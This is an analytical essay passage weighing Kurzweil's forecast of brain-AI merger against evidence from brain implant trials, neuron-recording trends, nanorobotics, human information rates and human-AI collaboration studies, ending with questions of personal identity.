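*Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Neuralink's pivotal trial in November. A pivotal trial is the study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Neuralink's is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The company did not announce how many people would take part or when the trial would finish. Precision Neuroscience has been preparing to sell its technology.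 *Precision Neuroscience appoints Nevro founder Alataris as president* (The Biotech Times, 2026) reports that the company hired commercial managers after raising $250 million.

Synchron's implant is the closest of these to Kurzweil's route, since surgeons insert it through the jugular vein, but his plan calls for enormous numbers of free-moving robots in far smaller vessels. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that Synchron, the leading company working through blood vessels, was preparing a pivotal trial for that year. By November it had stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its new version because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to the rest of the implant. Synchron said it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not required the pause, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组*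 (2026).

Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, has aims closer to Kurzweil's. It announced itself in January 2026 as a research company that planned to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. This approach would avoid much of the surgical risk if it worked, but its methods are much less mature than electrodes.

### Two million words from one man

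The most impressive evidence comes from decoding attempted speech. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tried to say a sentence, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he was attempting. Language models then chose the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

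He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, kept a full-time job, and communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. With his earlier methods, he had averaged six or seven. When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the final version of the decoder identified 99.2% of the words correctly.

Accuracy was lower in his everyday conversation. He rated 53% of sentences as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13% and judged 26% mostly correct, leaving about 8% wrong. In tests mostly using an earlier decoder, he was faster but less accurate when he mouthed words silently (50 words a minute at 96.5% accuracy) than when he tried to speak aloud (31 words a minute at over 99%). These results come from one person, whose implant needed wires through the skin and about twenty minutes of setup each day.

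Three years earlier, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* had reported 62 words a minute from another participant with ALS, but 23.8% of the words were wrong, with a vocabulary of the same size. Differences between the two participants could explain some of the improvement. But Card and colleagues also improved accuracy for their own participant by changing the decoder, with no new electrodes. This counts in Kurzweil's favour, because better software can make an implant much more useful without better hardware.

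### Reading, writing and enhancing

This system only reads the brain. Kurzweil's link would also have to write to it, by stimulating neurons in a way that the person experiences as a picture, a memory or an idea. Cochlear implants, one simple form of writing already in use, have given more than a million people a sense of hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve with about twenty electrodes. The user's brain learns to interpret the imprecise signals. Engineers know roughly where to send each sound because the nerve is arranged by pitch, but nobody has a comparable map for ideas.

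Implants that both stimulate the brain and read its signals are at an early stage. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that a stroke patient used one implant, made by the German company Cortec, both for stimulation to help recovery and to control a computer. Cortec's chief executive believed it was the first documented case. But delivering an answer from the cloud would require stimulation that conveys specific information, which stimulation to help a patient recover movement doesn't have to do.

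Restoring a lost ability is also a much easier goal than improving a healthy brain. For the man with ALS, 56 words a minute was at least eight times as fast as his alternatives. A healthy person talks at about 160 words a minute, so the same implant would be slower than speaking. Even for him, eye tracking was faster in a test with large on-screen targets, at 2.6 bits of information a second compared with 1.7 for the implant, though the implant was much better with small targets.

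Some companies want to go further. Paradromics (2026) says it aims to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and Vance writes in *The Merge* that Elon Musk imagines people and machines becoming one. But a trial showing that an implant helps paralysed people wouldn't show that it offers a healthy person enough to justify brain surgery. Phones, earphones and glasses already provide much of what a first implant for healthy people could offer.

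### How long would the field's own trend take?

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years, a pattern similar to Moore's law. They estimated that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within some fifteen years. Musacchio judges that the prediction has largely held, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

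More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gave 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) found 5.2 years for electrical recordings since 1990, and reported that Stevenson had revised his figure to six years.

Going from 1,000 neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain is an 86-million-fold increase, which takes

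log<sub>2</sub>(86,000,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings.

At 7.4 years each, that is 195 years. The table repeats the sum for smaller targets, counting from the end of 2026.

| Neurons recorded at once | Doublings from 1,000 | Wait at 7.4 years per doubling | Wait at 5.2 years per doubling | Doubling time needed to get there by the end of 2039 | Doubling time needed to get there by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
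| 10,000 | 3.3 | 25 years | 17 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 million | 10 | 74 years | 52 years | 16 months | 23 months |
| 86 billion | 26.4 | 195 years | 137 years | 6 months | 9 months |

Kurzweil expects brains to be linked to computers in the 2030s, so 2039 is the fairer deadline. Recording every neuron by then would require progress more than ten times as fast as even the newer estimate implies. Even starting from 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000, it would take 170 years at the original rate.

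Recording with light has improved much faster. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives a doubling time of 1.6 years for imaging, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest recordings in mice at about a million neurons. At that rate, reaching the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 16.4 doublings, or 26 years, which would be about 2053. This is the best numerical case for a timetable like Kurzweil's, and the date is less than a decade after his 2045.

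The method is hard to transfer to people, though. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) explains that it relies on animals genetically altered so that their neurons produce fluorescent proteins. Using it in humans would require making that alteration safe and getting light in and out of a large, opaque brain. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) points out that imaging more neurons also means giving up speed, clarity or depth. It extrapolated that recording every neuron in a mouse brain was between two decades and a century away.

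Zanichelli and colleagues tried to account for recording speed as well as the number of neurons recorded. They estimate that the effective amount of data in neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in species with very small brains.

All these figures describe the best laboratory recordings, mostly in animals. Devices that people can live with for years are harder to build, and a trend in reading brain activity doesn't show how quickly researchers will learn to write signals into the brain.

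### Does a useful link need every neuron?

The 195-year figure is a poor guide to when brain links will become useful. The man in the speech study needed only 256 electrodes. Neurons often fire in coordinated ways, so a sample can reveal much of what a larger group is doing. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* gives an example in which 20 numbers might accurately describe the activity of 100 neurons, in which case recording 200 would add little.

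How far this goes is unclear. In recordings of about a million neurons across the mouse cortex, sixteen patterns related to the animal's behaviour accounted for half of the variation in activity. The other half was spread over many more patterns, and researchers kept finding new ones as they included more neurons. Some of that second half could be unimportant, or it could include much of what the animal was perceiving and remembering.

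Speech may also be an unusually easy case. The brain turns a sentence into commands for the lips, jaw and tongue, and those commands come together in a small area of cortex. Researchers can train a decoder by showing someone a sentence and asking them to say it. Labelled examples of a half-formed idea are much harder to get, and the relevant activity may be scattered across the brain. A few thousand electrodes could therefore be enough for silent typing but not for sharing a train of thought with a computer.

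Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording found that their ability to predict when a neuron would fire improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of other neurons they recorded. On that pattern, each equal improvement requires doubling the number of neurons recorded, so going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 helps as much as going from 500,000 to a million.

If 10,000 well-placed electrodes were enough for a link that healthy people wanted, the newer trend would reach that number around 2044, close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Such a link would be a better way to control a computer and receive information from it, but it would fall far short of an extra neocortex.

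### Surgery, heat and power

Electrodes implanted in the brain damage some of the tissue they are meant to record. Each of Neuralink's threads displaces brain tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes, and the tissue can react by forming a scar around an implant. Many of the threads in Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain within weeks. The company restored his control of the cursor by changing the software. Its new patent describes a different approach, in which neurons grown outside the body would sit on the cortex and grow connections into it. Electrodes or a camera would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals in. The patent doesn't show that this works in a person.

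Tu's review of safety evidence, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026), lists neurological and wound complications from surgery, changes in the devices themselves, and the loss of abilities that users have come to depend on. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap between studies, so nobody can yet give a reliable complication rate for each design. Tu warns against treating any design as generally safe.

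Evidence on how long implants last is more encouraging. More than 90% of the electrodes in each of the speech study's four arrays still detected neurons after 19 months. One person has used the first version of Synchron's implant for over five years, and Paradromics (2026) reports stable recordings for more than four years in two sheep. Someone who got an implant at 30 might want it to work for fifty years, to avoid repeated operations to replace it.

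Heat and power become severe problems at the scale Kurzweil has in mind. If 86 billion robots shared 20 watts, as much as the brain itself uses, each would get less than a quarter of a billionth of a watt, and the brain would have to get rid of twice its normal heat. Reporting every millisecond whether each neuron had fired would produce 86 trillion bits a second before compression. The robots could reduce both figures by covering fewer neurons or sending only summaries, but summarizing would require them to do some computing, which also takes power.

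### How far have medical nanorobots got?

Existing nanorobots are much simpler than the ones Kurzweil describes. In 2018, Suping Li and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that they had injected mice with tiny tubes of folded DNA, which opened on contact with a protein on tumour blood vessels and released a clotting enzyme. The tubes could deliver a drug, but they had no motor, computer or way to send a message.

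A 2025 experiment from Deblina Sarkar's laboratory at MIT came closer. Her team attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain. There, the devices stimulated nearby neurons when the researchers shone near-infrared light on the head. This is good evidence that electronics can reach the brain without surgery. However, the devices depended on inflammation to reach their target, and they stimulated groups of neurons but did not record their activity.

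Earlier hopes for the field were too high. In 2013, *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience* predicted that nanoscale sensors and robots would revolutionise health care within five to ten years. That period ended in 2023 without such a revolution.

### Could AI speed up the work?

A defender of Kurzweil could reply that these trends reflect the work of human researchers. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, it could design better electrodes, decode more from each one and run far more of the research. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI and faster microscopes have already helped to cut the cost of mapping one neuron's connections from about $16,500, in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

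Based on the table of doublings, researchers would have to move four times as fast as the 5.2-year trend to record a million neurons by the end of 2039. To record every neuron by then, they would have to move ten to fifteen times as fast, depending on the trend used. A fourfold speedup is conceivable if AI takes over most of the design work, but a speedup of ten times or more is hard to believe because the field has to build physical devices and, as with new drugs, wait to see their long-term effects.

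Neuralink's history suggests roughly how long this could take. Musk founded the company in 2016, surgeons first implanted its device in a person in 2024, and the FDA approved its pivotal trial ten years after the company began. A nanobot company that started in 2027 and moved equally fast would get approval for its pivotal trial in 2037. To meet Kurzweil's 2013 prediction that the *average* person would have a link in the 2030s, it would then have less than three years to complete the trial, win approval for the product, manufacture the robots in huge numbers and persuade most people to have them put in their brains.

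AI could shorten the years before the first human trial, and governments could accept more risk for patients with no good alternative. They seem to have less reason to accept it for healthy people. If the schedule slipped by ten years, there would still be time for some kind of link before 2045, but it would resemble the one Kurzweil describes only if AI arrived early and quickly transformed laboratory work.

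## Would linking people to AI multiply human intelligence?

A working link could make people more capable, but there is little reason to expect gains near the size Kurzweil predicts. He bases his figures on growth in computing power, and a million times as much computing power doesn't make a mind a million times as intelligent. People also form and absorb ideas slowly, which a faster connection may not change. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, the result would be hard to distinguish from a person using a very good AI.

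### A billion, a million or a thousand

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, this refers to the total computing capacity that people will produce each year by then. His later figures are for the increase in people's own intelligence. In a 2024 interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he said that merging with AI would expand our intelligence a millionfold. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a 2026 interview, gives a thousandfold increase, dated 2035 in one place and 2045 in another.

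The 2005 figure looks far too high even for hardware alone. Kurzweil allowed 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for a brain that year, so ten billion brains come to 10<sup>26</sup>, and a billion times that is 10<sup>35</sup>. At late-2025 prices, a trillion dollars' worth of AI chips would do about 1.75 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second. Reaching 10<sup>35</sup> would take 39 more doublings, or until about 2090 at the recent pace of one every 20 months. Using his lower estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> for a brain brings the date forward only to about 2080.

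Multiplying intelligence is also harder to define than multiplying computing power, which can be measured in units starting from zero. IQ tests rank people against one another, so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. The PC Gamer journalist Rich Stanton called the millionfold claim so abstract as to be "essentially meaningless".

A millionfold increase in intelligence could mean thinking a million times as fast, in which case a person would get through a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. But thinking faster is different from thinking better. If each doubling of computing power improved thinking by the same amount, as it roughly has with chess ratings, a millionfold increase in computing power would bring only about 20 such improvements.

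### The case for merging

Kurzweil's best argument comes from evolution. In a 2014 TED talk, he said that our ancestors' brains gained extra neocortex about two million years ago, and that this made language, art and science possible. A synthetic neocortex could add more, without having to fit inside a skull. If he is right, the new abilities might be as hard for us to imagine as mathematics is for a chimpanzee.

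Deep learning gives this some support, because larger networks have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. But size isn't enough by itself, since long-finned pilot whales have almost twice as many neurons in the neocortex as people. Large networks also need training. A child spends years learning to use its brain, and an adult with a blank extension would have to do something similar. If the extension were already trained, its abilities would be those of an AI that could work without the adult.

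Elon Musk argues that people should merge with AI to keep up with it. He has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through their fingers is too slow, and that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let humans live in symbiosis with AI. Sam Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that a merger was probably the best outcome for humanity, since two separate species that wanted the same things would come into conflict. His idea of a merger didn't require an implant and included becoming close friends with a chatbot.

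Kurzweil similarly says that people won't be competing with AI because "AI is going inside ourselves." The argument appeals most to those who expect AI to surpass people whatever anyone does. But it holds only if the human part contributes something or at least stays in control, and both become difficult if that part is much slower than the AI.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast people turn information into behaviour. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second.

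To test whether slow fingers limit the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one requires 65 bits. One champion did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any need for fast hands. Other activities gave rates within a fairly narrow range.

| Activity | Bits per second |
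|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The senses take in far more information than people use. Each eye has about six million cone cells, the receptors for colour and detail, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. People use roughly one bit in every hundred million for the task they are doing, and nobody knows why the fraction is so small.

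Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well. By their method, the man with ALS who produced 56 words a minute through his speech implant communicated at about 4.7 bits per second, compared with about 13 for ordinary speech. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought.

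Speeding up only one direction also has limited benefits. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people working with AI agents, gives the time for an exchange of I bits as

t = αI/ρ<sub>in</sub> + (1 − α)I/ρ<sub>out</sub>

Here α is the share of the information that goes from the person to the AI, ρ<sub>in</sub> is the rate at which the person can express it, and ρ<sub>out</sub> is the rate at which the person can absorb the reply. Suppose an exchange contains 12,000 bits, a quarter of them from the person. If the person expresses 10 bits per second and reads 30, each direction takes five minutes. An implant that sent the person's side instantly would cut the total from ten minutes to five, but the person would have to absorb the replies faster to save any more time.

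### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of ten is a rough average that depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds, and another of about 13 for speech measured by its words. This threefold difference is small compared with the millionfold gain that some people hope for.

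Critics have objected more strongly to leaving out what the body does without conscious attention. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, said that including the signals for standing, walking or recovering from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", as Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. But he found the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

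Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that even a crude description of a moving body takes about 465 bits per second. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The choice carries one bit of information, which leaves out the throw, the effort and the fun. A blind and paralysed player using a camera and a robot could make the same choices without having anything like the same experience.

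This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but it gives little support to the idea of multiplying intelligence. Angle doubts that people are held back by the speed of their input and output, although his company would benefit if they were. He also warns against concluding that a simple device is enough. An implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to find one intended word, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

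*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) treats it as an open question whether people think much faster than they can act, because researchers have measured only what people do through their bodies. But reading more of the brain would also pick up words that someone considered and rejected. If users had to confirm which words they meant, their judgement would again limit how fast they could communicate.

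The bottleneck argument works better against Musk than against Kurzweil, because Musk wants a faster channel between a person and a computer, while Kurzweil wants to enlarge the system that thinks. Parts of the brain already communicate much faster than 10 bits per second. About 200 million nerve fibres connect its two halves. If each carried one signal per second, at the two bits per signal that Zheng and Meister use, together they could transmit up to 400 million bits per second. A synthetic neocortex connected that well wouldn't have to send everything through speech or conscious choice.

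Even then, the extra cortex might not make people decide any faster. The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions, already has about a billion neurons, while some models of decision-making need only a few thousand. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister suggests that the other neurons may help people switch quickly between tasks, as when a driver looks from the mirror to the road. Until researchers know what causes the limit, they can't say whether more neurons would remove it.

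But better thinking doesn't always require more bits. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most about five bits. That limit is the same for a beginner and a grandmaster, but the grandmaster chooses better moves. A link to AI could similarly improve someone's decisions without increasing their rate, but good advice on a screen could do the same.

### Would the machine need the person?

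In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that brain implants were unlikely to produce intelligence far beyond human level. Healthy people can already get most of the benefits, at much less risk, by using their eyes, ears and hands with a computer outside the body. The eye alone sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and much of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Sending the brain more data wouldn't help people think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it. Those parts make up most of the brain, so upgrading them would amount to building a human-level AI, which could run just as well outside the body.

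Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one brain to another. He argued that each brain represents concepts in its own format, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book. Jiang makes a related point about physical skills. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would not be enough, because the pattern would have to suit the other person's hands, muscles and sense of touch. Stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to transfer.

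A defender of merging could reply that AI and people may be good at different things for years, so combining them closely would beat either alone. This is plausible while AI still has important gaps, but it is only a temporary reason to merge. Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029, before the links he predicts for the 2030s.

The mismatch in speed also weakens the argument about keeping pace. If a linked person has to approve every important step, a rival AI that needs no approval will be faster. If the person approves only broad goals, the combination can go much faster, but the person's role is then much like that of someone giving an AI orders through a keyboard. A short order can achieve a lot when the AI understands the context, so slow communication doesn't stop people from directing powerful systems. An implant also doesn't solve the separate problem of getting those systems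 to follow orders.

### How well do people and AI work together?

Experiments with ordinary computers give some idea of what combining people with AI can achieve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes below are differences in performance, measured roughly in standard deviations. A negative number means the combination did worse.

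| Combination compared with | Tasks included | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI | Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI | Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| The better of people or AI | Those where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The better of people or AI | Those where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

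AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. Creative tasks seemed to be an exception, though with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance. The relative strength of the people and the AI made a larger difference. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

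Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so a person with poor judgement could overrule a correct answer from the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to show that dividing the work this way helps.

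A later trial, reported by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, found much the same problem. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnosing written cases, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. As AI improves, it will do better alone than with a human partner on more tasks, so people will be less likely to add to its intelligence.

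None of these people had implants, and most had little practice with the system they used. An implant might let a person and an AI exchange partial ideas or signs of doubt that are hard to put into words, and years of use might teach the person when to rely on the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, and a merger might help most with those. But people's main difficulty in the experiments was knowing whether to trust the AI or themselves, and a faster connection wouldn't obviously make that easier. It could make it harder if the AI's suggestions felt like the user's own thoughts.

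### Would it still be the same person?

If nearly all of the enlarged mind were artificial, it might be more intelligent but no longer be the person who got the implant. Kurzweil replies that replacing a tiny part of someone's brain with a device that does the same job wouldn't turn them into someone else, and neither would replacing another part the next day. He thinks the person would survive even if every part were eventually replaced this way, because identity lies in a continuing pattern and the body already constantly replaces its material.

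The philosopher John Searle described how this might go wrong in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips gradually take over a patient's brain, the patient goes blind but hears their own voice say that they can see a red object. Their behaviour stays the same while their conscious experience shrinks. Searle offered this as one possibility, and it is hard to believe that someone's experience could fade without affecting anything they said. But if it is possible, gradual replacement doesn't guarantee survival, and an observer couldn't tell whether the patient had survived.

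Kurzweil's link would also add to the brain, which his argument about replacement doesn't cover. A device that does the work of a few lost neurons preserves what the person could already do, but a millionfold extension would make the original brain a tiny part of a system with its own abilities and perhaps its own aims. Jiang argues that people need to recognise and confirm an expression as theirs before others can hold them responsible for it. According to the Lifeboat Foundation summary, Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people won't be able to tell whether an idea came from their brain or the computer.
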